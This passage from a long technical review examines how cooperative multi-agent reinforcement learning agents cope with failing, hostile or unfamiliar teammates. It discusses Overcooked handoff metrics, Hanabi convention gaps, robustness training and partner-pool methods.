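| Level-Based Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Pursuit of a fleeing agent | 395.3 | 479.8 | 346.8 | 420.3 |
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |

MARTA improved the average in all twelve comparisons, but some of the percentages in the paper make the gains look larger than they are. The largest, 116.7 per cent, is a rise from 2.57 to 5.57 in StarCraft with three agents. The standard deviation of the lower score was 3.14, so three runs are too few to measure the gain reliably. StarCraft tests usually scale rewards so that a perfect battle earns 20 points. If these did, both teams did poorly.

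In foraging, MARTA raised QMIX's score by 44.6 per cent, to 0.94. VDN scored the same without MARTA, even though its test had faults in 40 per cent of steps and QMIX's had them in only 20 per cent. The choice of learning method therefore mattered at least as much as the fault training. The percentage gains in Traffic Junction mean little, because the scores are negative and a percentage gain depends on where the scale's zero is. The pursuit results are the most convincing, because both methods gained about 21 per cent, several times the typical difference between training runs.

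The Switcher's timing also appears to matter. When Mguni and colleagues replaced it with random triggers in the pursuit game, the team did much worse. In StarCraft, MARTA more than doubled the scores of three-member teams but raised the scores of eight-member teams by less than 10 per cent. The researchers note that a single fault does more damage in a small team, which has fewer members to make up for it.

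These faults are much milder than a crash. At most one agent can lose control at each step, and it may be working again at the next. In the StarCraft test of QMIX with three agents, the probability of a fault at each step was 20 per cent and the faulty agent varied, so each agent lost only about 7 per cent of its actions. An agent with these faults is more like the noisy partners that Gonzales and colleagues tested than a partner that has stopped working.

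### Hostile teammates

A hostile teammate can deliberately mislead the others and choose when to do harm. In 2023, Li and colleagues modelled this problem as a Bayesian game, in which players act on beliefs about each other's unknown types. Here, a teammate's type determines whether it cooperates or works against the team. For example, an agent in a cooking game might see its partner carry off several onions, conclude that the partner is probably hostile, and stop handing things over.

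Mguni and colleagues compared MARTA with this method in traffic, foraging, pursuit and StarCraft. When the same agent malfunctioned at a constant rate in training and in the test, the two methods did about equally well. When any agent could malfunction at any step of the test, MARTA did better in all four games, with fewer collisions in traffic and more captures in pursuit, for example. This may be because a belief about which teammate is hostile helps little when the fault keeps moving from one agent to another. The comparison therefore favours MARTA in a setting that suited the other method poorly, and doesn't show which would cope better with a teammate that is hostile throughout.

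In Traffic Junction, MARTA also performed worse when the test faults differed from the training faults than when they matched.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience* (2025) tested harmful teammates on a much larger scale, using 18 tasks based on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids. The researchers disturbed the agents' actions in three ways: with random choices, with the choice that looked worst for the team at that moment, and with a policy trained to harm the team over time. They disturbed either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly, and did the same with the agents' observations.

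The best learning method depended on the type of disturbance. MADDPG, in which each agent learns with a value estimate based on the whole team's actions, was more robust to disturbed actions. MAPPO and HAPPO, which limit how far each update can change a policy, did better with disturbed observations.

### What robustness costs when nobody fails

Training for failures can make a team worse at its normal work. In Zhao and colleagues' battle with eight Marines, training with a fixed crash rate of 1 per cent led to a win rate of 86.9 per cent in tests with the same crash rate, compared with 94.1 per cent after ordinary training. About 92 per cent of these test battles had no crash, so most of the drop must have come from normal battles. The researchers think that ordinary training already worked well for this easy battle, and that occasional crashes only added noise to learning.

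Training with a fixed crash rate of 10 per cent gave a better trade-off. By the same rough estimate, this team won about 92 per cent of battles without a crash, compared with 98 per cent for the ordinary team, and about 68 per cent of battles with a crash, compared with 52. It would therefore win more battles overall if each Marine crashed more than about 4 per cent of the time. Results vary enough between training runs that the true threshold could be quite different, but this estimate fits the tests, in which the ordinary team did better at a crash rate of 1 per cent and slightly worse at 5 per cent.

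At a test crash rate of 1 per cent, the lowest that Zhao and colleagues used, the team trained with the adjusted crash rate won at least as often as the ordinary team in all four battles. The robot that Khoshnazar and colleagues trained with hidden delays also did no worse when the giver was prompt. These results suggest that when a team prepared for failures or delays does worse in normal conditions, the loss often comes from the way the team trained and can be avoided.

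Mguni and colleagues' table of final scores includes only games with faults, so it can't show whether MARTA makes a healthy team worse. It does show that MARTA can slow learning at first. In Traffic Junction with QMIX, the team with MARTA finished with a better score than the team without it, but its average score over the whole of training was about 42 per cent worse.

Replacing poorly chosen training settings may improve both a team's normal performance and its handling of disturbances. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience* varied 15 settings, including the learning rate and whether all agents share one network. The best combination raised normal performance by an average of 53 per cent, robustness by 35 per cent and resilience by 60 per cent. Sharing one network, a common practice, could reduce robustness. Teams that cooperated better also tended to be more robust under mild disturbances,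 but this relationship weakened as the disturbances grew, so high normal performance is a poor guide to how a team will handle a severe failure.

### Whether different faults test the same ability

A team can look robust when faults are random and fragile when they are placed to do the most harm. Suppose a game has a single critical step, at which a fault would lose the game. If faults strike a tenth of all steps at random, the team loses one game in ten. If a Switcher can place one fault per game, it will choose the critical step and the team will lose every time. The random test gives a better estimate of how often the team will fail in practice, provided real faults are equally random, but the worst-case test is better for finding the weak point.

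Real faults may fit neither pattern. Zhao and colleagues let each agent crash independently, but a power cut or a bug in shared software could stop several agents at once. A team trained under their rule against games with too many crashes would be especially unprepared for this. A realistic test would need data on how often agents fail, how long the failures last and whether agents tend to fail together.

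How long a fault lasts also changes what the agent needs to learn. If its partner loses one step in five, the agent can usually wait a little longer, but if the partner has stopped for good, the agent needs a fallback.

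## Counting handoffs and testing single situations

Two cooks in Counter Circuit can earn the same score by passing onions over the counter or by each carrying their own around the ring. A pair that passes onions will probably lose more if one cook stops, but the score doesn't show this while both are working. Biswas and colleagues therefore count handoffs directly.

### How to recognise a useful handoff

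They describe actions in STRIPS, a notation from automated planning that represents a situation as a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The table shows one onion's path from the dispenser to the pot.

| Cook | Action | Main precondition | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Takes an onion | First cook's hands are free | First cook holds the onion |
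| First | Puts it on the counter | First cook holds the onion | The onion is on the counter |
| Second | Picks it up | The onion is on the counter | Second cook holds the onion |
| Second | Puts it in the pot | Second cook holds the onion | The onion is in the pot |

Write add(a) for the facts that action a makes true and pre(b) for the preconditions of action b. Two actions by different agents, with b after a, are interdependent if they share at least one fact:

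add(a) ∩ pre(b) ≠ ∅

Here a is the giver's action, such as putting the onion on the counter, and b is the receiver's, such as picking it up. Taking an onion and then putting it down also fits the formula, but one cook does both, so that cook isn't relying on a partner.

Two cooks could pass the same onion back and forth all game, and every exchange would satisfy this formula. Biswas and colleagues therefore call a handoff constructive only if the object also ends up in the goal and the agents do not pass it in a loop. The first condition excludes handoffs where the receiver drops the onion on another counter and forgets it. The second may occasionally exclude a sensible move, such as returning an onion because the nearest pot is full.

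### Agents that ignore a partner's help

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents trained to work with unfamiliar partners. The agents played with copies of themselves, a scripted partner, models that imitate people, and real people. The study recruited 36 participants, including five for a pilot. It used two game layouts, Forced Coordination, which requires cooperation, and Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional.

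In Counter Circuit, the scripted partner passed objects for the agent to use. The four agents left between 76 and 100 per cent of these offers unused. Two of them, HSP and FCP, scored 0 with this partner, and a third, MEP, scored 0.83. An agent that ignored the offers but could work alone should still have served some soup in this kitchen, so a preference for working alone can't fully explain such low scores. A counter full of objects may also have confused the agents, just as the plates that Gessler and colleagues left around Cramped Room confused the self-play agents.

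Real people fared somewhat better, but the agents still wasted much of their work.

| Kitchen | People's offers that the agents left unused | Correlation between reward and constructive handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 37–41% | 0.81 |
| Counter Circuit | 70–98% | 0.19 |

The correlation in Forced Coordination is high partly because a team there can't score without handoffs. A linear fit on the number of constructive handoffs would account for about 66 per cent of the variation in reward in that kitchen, but only about 4 per cent in Counter Circuit (0.19² ≈ 0.04). A good score in Counter Circuit is therefore very weak evidence that an agent cooperates.

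These results complicate the idea that training makes agents too dependent, because an agent can also depend too little and waste its partner's effort. In the onion example from the theory section, passing to a partner that takes 30 per cent of the onions, as the most receptive agent in Counter Circuit did, earns an average of 5 points, while carrying earns 8. By these illustrative numbers, a person would do better to stop offering help to any of the four agents.

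An agent that never uses its partner's onions could look good in a test with a motionless partner, because it loses nothing when the onions stop coming and may keep making soup at its usual speed. But it is a poor partner for anyone who has learned to rely on handoffs. A developer would need to test both whether an agent accepts useful help and whether it can work without that help.

Asking people about their partners may not reveal the problem. Participants rated the agents as responsive even though the agents left many of their offers unused. A person who sees an agent move out of the way and serve soup may not notice how few of the soups contain onions that the person passed. Some of the unused objects may not have been meant as offers, since people also put things down to free their hands.

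*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) gives a clearer example of agents that fail to learn a useful handoff. In its Pipeline kitchen, three cooks can work like an assembly line, each passing objects to the next. The researchers wrote a simple program that does this. Agents trained with MAPPO earned 68 per cent less than the program, and agents trained with HAPPO earned 63 per cent less. None of the agents had an unfamiliar partner, so they had failed to discover the assembly line themselves.

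### Rewarding agents for handoffs

One remedy for agents that hand over too little is to reward handoffs. Biswas and colleagues tried this with their measure, adding a bonus for constructive handoffs to the training reward with a weight of 0.3. The conditions on a constructive handoff matter here because agents in training will exploit a bonus they can earn without making soup.

Sheng and Paleja tested a simpler bonus, which agents earned whenever one put down an object and another soon picked it up. They compared it with ordinary MAPPO training and with a bonus for influencing a teammate, averaging scores over 12 training runs in two kitchens with three cooks.

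| Kitchen | No bonus | Handoff bonus | Influence bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105.1 | 48.0 | 155.5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 | 107.7 | 195.6 |

The handoff bonus lowered the average score by more than half in Pipeline and by 39 per cent in Asymmetric Advantages. Results also varied much more between runs. In some runs the agents passed objects back and forth to collect the bonus, while in others they largely ignored it. A rule against loops would remove the incentive for this passing, but it might not help the agents that ignored the bonus.

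The influence bonus doesn't single out handoffs. At each step, the training program identifies the action likely to change the kitchen most, counting changes in where the agents and objects are and who is holding what. One predictor estimates from the current situation how likely a teammate is to take that action within the next four steps. A second predictor makes the same estimate but also knows what the agent has just done. The agent's bonus is proportional to the increase:

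bonus ∝ max(chance given the situation and the agent's action − chance given the situation alone, 0)

Suppose a teammate has a 20 per cent chance of taking the important action soon, and this rises to 50 per cent once the agent puts an onion within reach. The agent earns a bonus for the 30-point increase, but nothing for passing an onion that doesn't affect what its teammate does.

This bonus also depends on timing. In Pipeline, extending the window from one step to four raised the average score by 31.7 per cent, probably because a teammate often has to walk before it can respond. Extending it further to seven steps lowered the score by 32.1 per cent. Over a longer window, it is harder to tell whether the agent's help caused the teammate's action, because the teammate might have taken it anyway.

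These scores come from agents playing with the teammates they trained with, so they show that a bonus can help agents discover useful ways to work together, but not how those agents would cope if a teammate stopped. A bonus for handoffs could make them less able to cope, because it rewards agents for relying on each other whether or not they have a fallback.

### Why many handoffs need not mean a fragile team

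A count of constructive handoffs doesn't measure how much a team would lose if its agents could no longer make them. Suppose two teams each pass ten onions successfully, so both have ten constructive handoffs. The givers in the first team use plain passing, while those in the second use the timed fallback. If the receivers then stop, the first team loses 100 points (10 × 10) and the second loses 45 (10 × 4.5), using the losses per onion from the onion example.

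Counting handoffs can also miss dependence entirely. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents relied on their partner's direction of travel, with no object changing hands. An agent that waits forever for an onion may have no successful handoffs, even though it is extremely dependent on its partner.

To measure what a team would lose, an experimenter has to compare its result with a version in which one agent contributes nothing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) makes this comparison to decide how much credit each agent should get during training:

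credit = team's reward − reward without the agent's contribution

In one of its set-ups, an agent called the Thinker writes text that a second agent, the Solver, uses to answer a question. During training, the Solver also answers without that text. If this answer is as good as the one produced with the text, the Thinker gets no credit, even though the Solver read everything the Thinker wrote.

In the onion example, this comparison would distinguish plain passing from passing with a fallback, which the handoff count can't do. But the comparison is harder to define in a kitchen. Removing a cook also leaves more room to move, while freezing it in a corridor blocks the way, so the experimenter has to choose which kind of absence to measure.

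Another option is to record failed handoffs as well as successful ones. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of teams that plan tasks in simulated homes, does this for jobs in which agents pass objects using a shared surface, such as a table. It counts successful handoffs, times when the giver overfills the surface, and times when the receiver waits at an empty one. Overfilling suggests that the giver isn't considering whether the receiver can keep up, and waiting suggests that the receiver has nothing useful to do without the giver. The test scores coordination separately from task success, so a team can pass objects smoothly and still fail the task.

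### Tests for single situations

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, test an agent's response to one awkward situation at a time. They took the idea from unit testing in software engineering, where a programmer gives a small part of a program an unusual input and checks that the output is right. A cooperating agent can face an unusual kitchen state or unusual behaviour from its partner, so they looked for difficult cases of both.

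They began with general problems, such as a counter full of objects or a partner that has stopped playing. They turned each one into specific starting positions where a person could easily see what the agent should do, and set a time limit for doing it. They made several versions of each test with the cooks and objects in slightly different places, because such details can change what a learned agent does even when they shouldn't matter. Finally, they looked for more cases by watching trained agents and by playing with them while deliberately behaving oddly.

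In one test, the partner is carrying a finished soup and insists on taking it to the serving counter, but the agent is in the way. The agent passes if it moves aside. Another test directly checks for a fallback. The partner stands still, as if the player had left the keyboard, and the agent must pick up the soup and deliver it. A single view of the kitchen can't show whether the partner has stopped for good or just paused, so the agent should need a memory of earlier steps to tell.

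Knott and colleagues divided the tests into three groups. State tests have a right answer that barely depends on the partner, such as picking up a soup left on a counter. In partner tests, the right answer depends on what the partner is doing at that moment, and in memory tests it also depends on what the partner did before. Each agent's score is the share of attempts it passes, with 50 attempts per test. The researchers used four new kitchens to check the approach outside the layouts where they had developed it.

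None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent. Higher scores were possible, since a hand-designed planner, set to be as capable as possible, passed 86 per cent of the state tests, 95 per cent of the partner tests and 75 per cent of the memory tests. But this planner has almost no memory, so it is unclear whether the memory tests really measure memory. A cook that always does the most useful job it can see may take over from an idle partner without working out that the partner has stopped.

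### Why average reward missed the failures

Knott and colleagues also measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated people. Half were programs that imitated recorded games, and half were versions of the planner with human-like limits, such as pausing to think or sometimes taking a longer route. Comparing the two kinds shows how little this average can reveal. The table gives results, averaged over the four kitchens, for the best imitation program and for the planner whose settings best matched the recorded games.

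| Simulated person | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation program | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planner | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The planner earned only 8 per cent more reward but passed nearly four times as many state tests. Average reward weights each situation by how often it comes up, so rare failures barely affect it. For example, if an agent gets stuck in one game in fifty and loses half its soups in that game, its average reward falls by only 1 per cent, which a developer could easily overlook.

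More games with real people would not easily solve the problem. The researchers tried this early on, but people's play varied so much that the study would have needed a huge sample. Even then, the rarest situations might never have come up.

When Knott and colleagues had training games start from situations recorded in games between people, agents generally passed more of the tests. But average reward stayed the same for agents that trained with imitation programs and fell for those that trained with planners. A developer who looked only at reward would have rejected a change that made the agents better at handling unusual situations.

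Gessler and colleagues later found that a similar method raised scores with strangers, but they took their starting situations from games among the test partners. The recorded human games may have contained many situations that the simulated people seldom created. If so, practising those situations would improve the test results more than the average reward.

Training with a varied pool of partners also had mixed results. Training with 20 imitation programs improved both test results and average reward compared with training with one, but training with 20 planners usually made no difference or did harm. Knott and colleagues suspect that the planners differed too much for the agents to learn from all of them in the time available. A pool with ten of each gave the best overall results.

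An agent that passes every test may still be unreliable, because the designers can only test for problems they think of. They also discarded situations with more than one reasonable answer. If the partner has empty hands, for instance, the agent could sensibly fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on which task the partner prefers to leave to the agent. Conventions matter most in these situations, so an agent could pass all the tests and still clash with a partner that divides the work differently.

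### Measuring where players use conventions

In most games, it is hard to say how an agent would act without a convention, so there is nothing to compare its behaviour with. Hanabi is an exception, because the rules, the hints and the visible cards determine exactly how likely a card is to fail if a player takes every hint literally. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compare this probability with what actually happens:

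convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. After setting aside the cards in view, eight cards could still be the hidden one, and three of them would fit. Going only by the hints' literal content, playing the card has a 5/8 (62.5 per cent) chance of failing. If players make many such plays and only 10 per cent fail, that is 52.5 percentage points below the literal estimate, and the players must have inferred more from their partner's choice of hints than the hints' literal content.

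A positive gap can arise without a shared convention if one player tends to give hints about cards that are safe to play. A player who plays only cards that are certain to fit will always have a gap of zero, so a zero gap doesn't prove that hints carry no extra meaning.

The gap was 26.2 points in games between people on a public website whose community publishes and teaches its conventions. In simulated games between simple rule-based programs, it was −0.6 points. These figures describe the players tested, and casual human players would probably have a smaller gap than this community.

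Games between people and three AI agents give more direct evidence of reliance. Two of the agents choose hints by reasoning about what the person should do, while the third, called Outer, does not. People took about the same risk with all three, playing cards that had an average 38 to 41 per cent chance of failing based only on what the hints literally said. These plays failed 14.4 per cent of the time with one of the first two agents and 34.4 per cent of the time with Outer. People seem to have kept reading extra meaning into hints even when the hints contained little of it. Two participants made 53 per cent of the human plays, but the difference in failure rates also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different agents.

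### What happens when a convention is blocked

In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal used the convention gap to find the situations in which players rely on conventions. They studied people and five levels of agents trained by Off-Belief Learning. Agents at the first level learn to take their partner's past actions literally, and agents at each later level learn to interpret those actions as though an agent from the previous level had chosen them. The gap rises from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth.

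Most of the fifth level's gap comes from the agents' habit of playing a card immediately after the partner gives a hint about its colour. The hint doesn't reveal the card's rank, so 41.1 per cent of these plays should fail, but only 0.8 per cent do. This suggests that the agents use a colour hint to mean "play this card".

People also use a convention that the agents almost never do, in which a player hints about one card to tell the partner to play another. In one version, the partner immediately plays a card that no hint has pointed to. Such plays would be expected to fail 69.6 per cent of the time but fail only 5.7 per cent. An agent that takes the hint to be about the card it points to would miss the message.

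Fukushima and Puphal then tested how much the fifth-level agents relied on their conventions. They divided the plays into narrow categories and chose the eight that contributed most to the convention gap. Whenever an agent was about to make a play in one of these categories, the program blocked it and the agent took its next choice. For comparison, they also blocked plays at random equally often, because blocking any common move can disrupt a game.

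Blocking the largest of these categories lowered the average score by 0.39 points out of 25, but blocking random plays equally often lowered it by 0.27. The difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents had other ways to use the same information. For instance, when the researchers blocked every immediate response to a colour hint, the agents often played the card a turn later, and their score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. When the researchers forbade them to play any card known only by its colour, their score fell by 5.77 points.

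Blocking the eight categories one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, while blocking them all at once lowered it by 1.84. A convention can therefore account for much of the gap and still be easy to replace, as long as the agents have another way to act on the hint. The agents could not retrain after the change, so agents that could adjust would probably lose less.

Handoffs can be replaceable in the same way. Two cooks in Counter Circuit may pass dozens of onions and lose fairly little if they have to carry them instead. In Forced Coordination, each soup needs only one dish to be handed over, but blocking that handoff would stop all deliveries. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to block the handoff and see whether the cooks find another way to make the soup.

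## Training experiments that aim to reduce dependence

Agents playing cooks that have trained only with each other have little reason to learn a second way of making soup. Researchers have tried to give them a reason by changing the training games. Other-Play shuffles labels. Researchers have also used saved starting situations to add unfamiliar kitchens, and hidden start delays and induced crashes to disturb a familiar partner. Most work on unfamiliar partners is more direct and trains each agent with many different partners.

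### Training with a pool of partners

Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, has two stages. The developer first runs self-play several times with different random seeds and saves each agent early in training, midway and at the end. These saved agents form a partner pool. The finished agents may follow different conventions, and the early ones are clumsier versions of them. In the second stage the pool stops learning, and a new agent π trains with partners drawn from it at random. If the pool contains m partners π₁ to πₘ, the aim is to:

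maximise the average of J(π, πᵢ) over all m partners

Unlike in self-play, only the new agent adapts, so it can't settle into private habits with a partner that is learning them too.

The onion example shows what such a pool can teach. Suppose that half the partners take 99 per cent of passed onions, while the other half, saved before they had learned the handoff, take none. The cook then earns the following per onion:

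| Cook's behaviour | With reliable partners | With partners that take nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes | 11.90 | 2.00 | 6.95 |
| Passes with fallback | 11.46 | 7.00 | 9.23 |
| Always carries | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Identifies the partner, then passes or carries | 11.90 | 8.00 | 9.95 |

Plain passing is the best choice in self-play but the worst one here. The fallback is the best fixed habit, and a cook that can quickly tell its partners apart does even better. A cook that has discovered neither the fallback nor how to tell partners apart does best to carry every onion itself, which avoids depending on anyone but loses 3.9 points per onion when partners are reliable.

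### Partners with unusual preferences

A half-trained cook is clumsy, but it has learned only from the reward for making soup. People may also have preferences about how they work. In 2023, Yu and colleagues introduced hidden-utility self-play, which adds partners with such preferences to the training pool.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, used this method to create partners for training and testing. They listed events that can happen in the kitchen and gave each partner a private reward based on them:

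hidden reward = w₁ × event 1 + w₂ × event 2 + …

The weights w differ between partners, and the other agent never observes them. One partner lost a lot of reward for taking a dish from the dispenser, and another gained reward for staying on the same square. Each partner trained with a second agent that learned the best response to it. The researchers then kept the pairs whose best responses differed most, since two odd partners with the same best response add little variety.

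In the last stage of hidden-utility self-play, a single agent trains with the selected partners, as in Fictitious Co-Play. A partner that avoids dishes is especially useful, because the agent must fetch the dishes itself or serve very little soup.

### Whether the agent depends on how the pool was made

A large pool of training partners may still have little of the variety that matters. Khoshnazar and colleagues' robot, for example, trained with up to eight past versions of its giver, but all of them started promptly. In October 2026, Simmons and colleagues compared several ways of making a pool in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One agent controlled the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so they had to cooperate.

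One group of agents trained with a Fictitious Co-Play pool made from 15 self-play runs, each saved at three skill levels. Another trained with 45 partners that had human-like limits. These partners took about 140 to 190 milliseconds to respond and missed small changes in speed and tilt. A third came from population-based training, in which 46 agents learned by playing with one another. The last trained in pairs in which both agents adapted.

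Simmons and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and tested them with new partners made by all four methods. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 280.1 points with new partners made by their own method and 232.6 with the others. For agents from population-based training, the averages were 277.9 and 242.9. Agents trained with delayed partners scored higher with partners made by the other methods, averaging 266.6 points, compared with 203.4 with partners made by their own. The researchers conclude that the first two groups depend on the procedure that produced their training partners.

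However, the delayed partners were the hardest for every agent to work with, so leaving them behind raises the average and meeting them lowers it. The published averages and differences imply the following scores, which separate the two effects better:

| Agent's training partners | Tested with Fictitious Co-Play partners | Tested with partners from the other two methods | Tested with delayed partners |
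|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280 | 258 | 183 |
| Delayed | 277 | 262 | 203 |

Between the first two columns of scores, the Fictitious Co-Play agents lost about 22 points. The agents trained with delayed partners lost 15, although their partners in both columns came from methods they had never encountered. Most of the loss therefore reflects harder partners, and only about 7 points seem to come from dependence on the method. The gap with delayed partners is larger, at 20.8 points, but the margin of error runs from almost zero to 43.7. The agents seem to depend on how their pool was made, though much less than the drop from 280.1 to 232.6 suggests.

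Training with slow partners did not noticeably hurt performance with quick ones. When paired with partners that none of them had trained with, the delay-trained agents did about as well as agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play or population-based training.

### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

Agents can also train in many different kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (November 2026) combined this with a partner pool in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. The pool contained early, middle and late versions of six agents, each of which learned through self-play in randomly generated kitchens with the onions, pots and serving counter in different places. A new agent then trained with this pool, again in random kitchens.

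The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. To do this well, it had to predict what its partner would do. When the researchers removed this task, the agent's scores with unfamiliar partners fell.

A simple foraging game helps separate the effects of varied partners and varied environments. Two agents earn reward only if they both go to the same goal, out of two, and stay there. Agents trained with fixed goal positions failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with a pool of partners. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the goal positions and the partner were new, these self-play agents earned about half as much as agents trained with both kinds of variety. Varied environments therefore did not stop the agents from forming conventions.

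Zhang and colleagues trained agents in Overcooked without using any of the five standard layouts. On average across those five layouts, their agents scored higher with unfamiliar partners than agents that had trained on the same layouts using self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or three other methods. The single-layout agents also failed in 100 other new layouts, where the agents trained with both kinds of variety did best.

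The new method's advantage did not come from an unusually varied pool. The researchers compared its pool with those of Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, which trains partners to follow incompatible conventions. They measured how differently the members of each pool acted in the same situations, with 0 meaning that they all acted alike.

| Layout | Pool from varied kitchens | Fictitious Co-Play pool | CoMeDi pool |
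|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.387 | 0.242 | 0.389 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.245 | 0.384 | 0.456 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.334 | 0.377 | 0.493 |
| Cramped Room | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.467 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.308 | 0.281 | 0.342 |

The new pool was less varied than the Fictitious Co-Play pool in three layouts and than the CoMeDi pool in all five. The varied kitchens and the prediction task probably contributed more to the improvement than the partners did. One reason could be wider state coverage, which Gessler and colleagues think matters most in Overcooked.

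Seventy-three people each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in one of two layouts, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Across the two layouts, the agent with both kinds of variety scored highest. People also found it more adaptable and less likely to get in their way.

The agents also changed how much they relied on their partner. In one Coordination Ring situation, an agent holds an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion and the upper pot contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to use the nearest pot, where someone still had to add a third onion, but with a poorly trained partner it tended to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself. This is a single example, but in all five layouts the partner's skill affected the agents' choices more than chance would explain.

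### When agents learn what their partner is like

This kind of adjustment requires an agent to keep some record of its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents with cooks of many speeds. The agents that couldn't assign their partner's job kept a much poorer record than those that could, and a poorer one even than agents trained with only one partner. The paper's title says that partner modelling emerges "only when it matters", which is slightly too strong, because agents without this control still kept some record.

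The agent normally had to wait two steps between actions. When the researchers made it faster, it learned to ignore its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work itself.

In another test, the agent could observe only its own position, direction and the object in its hands. Its partner prepared ingredients but took some of its actions at random. Agents with memory that had trained with a wide range of such partners served an average of 9.43 soups with new partners. Agents with memory that had trained with a single partner served 5.8, and agents without memory served 1.08. The agent couldn't assign its partner a job, but it could do more of the work itself when food failed to appear.

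### Changing the partner in the middle of a game

An agent that has worked out what its partner is like must also be able to revise that judgement if the partner changes. Mon-Williams and colleagues taught their agents to do this by having them practise with partners that changed partway through a game.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, built this ability into the method itself, which they call TALENTS. They recorded games between many agents, trained a network to predict each agent's next task, and sorted the agents' behaviour into K types. The cooperating agent then learned a response to each type. During play, every type has a weight, and the agent responds to the type with the largest one. After each partner action, the program updates the weights in two steps:

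1. new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−η × loss)
2. final weight = (1 − α) × new weight + α/K

A type's loss is large if it assigned a low probability to the action the partner took, and η controls how fast the weights change. The second step divides a small share α of the weight equally among all types, so no type's weight can shrink to almost nothing.

For example, suppose there are two types of partner, and each action is twice as likely under the partner's true type as under the other. After 200 actions by the original partner, a rule without the second step would need about 200 actions by the new partner to undo the evidence. With the second step and α = 0.02, about six would be enough.

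Li and colleagues tested this by switching the partner halfway through games in four layouts. The version without sharing earned noticeably less in the second half because it kept responding to the old partner. The full method was more robust to the change.

CooT adapts more slowly. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on recorded games between 36 partners with hidden preferences and agents that had learned the best response to each partner. The transformer takes the last five games with its current partner as input and predicts the best-response agent's next action. Its parameters stay fixed during play, so it adapts only through the changing record of recent games.

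In Coordination Ring, the researchers switched CooT between partners that preferred to keep moving, stay still or avoid dishes. CooT needed between one and six games to reach its usual score with the new partner, with an average of 3.67. CooT's record covers only the last five games, so after five games with the new partner it contains nothing about the old one. This may explain much of the recovery. Longer records lowered CooT's scores, which the researchers attribute to outdated information.

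These results don't show which method adapts best, because the games, partners and definitions of recovery differ. But a method that takes several games to recover would help little if an agent's partner stopped halfway through their only game together.

CooT's results by layout also show how far it remains from a good response. The table compares its scores with those of an agent trained by hidden-utility self-play. The last column gives CooT's average score as a share of what the best response to each partner earned.

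| Layout | Hidden-utility self-play | CooT | CooT's share of best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 134.0 | 129.5 | 62% |
| Bothway Coordination | 55.0 | 101.9 | 96% |
| Coordination Ring | 41.1 | 38.3 | 47% |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 29.4 | 46.0 | 50% |
| Counter Circuit | 21.4 | 28.3 | 30% |

CooT did best relative to this standard in Bothway Coordination, where the cooks work in separate areas, and worst in Counter Circuit, where cooks can gain from optional handoffs. In a test with 36 people in Coordination Ring, CooT averaged 63.5 points, and the best of the three other methods averaged 53.0. Half of the participants chose CooT as their favourite partner.

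### Working out which skills a partner lacks

A partner may leave a job undone because it prefers a different job or because it can't do this one. Waiting might help in the first case but not the second. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to identify which skills its partner lacks, without training on a pool of partners.

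The agent represents its partner as a list of skills, each either present or absent. After a task, it considers 500 possible lists and uses a planner to work out how the team would have acted if each list were correct. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. It treats a skill as present if the skill appears in more than half of the lists kept so far, then plans the next task around this estimate.

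In a simulated household with 20 skills, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. The partner could correct the agent when their plans conflicted. With a partner that had most of the skills, corrections fell from about 75 per cent of actions to less than 30 per cent, and with a much less able partner they fell to below 5 per cent.

A version of Overcooked with ten skills was harder. One type of partner couldn't handle vegetables, another couldn't cut food or deliver dishes, and a third couldn't handle plates or deliver dishes. After five tasks, the agent still misjudged about two of a partner's ten skills. It assigned far fewer jobs that partners couldn't do, but for two of the three types it needed about as many corrections as before. Several plans were equally good in this kitchen, so the agent could learn a partner's skills without learning its conventions, meaning which plan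 it would follow.

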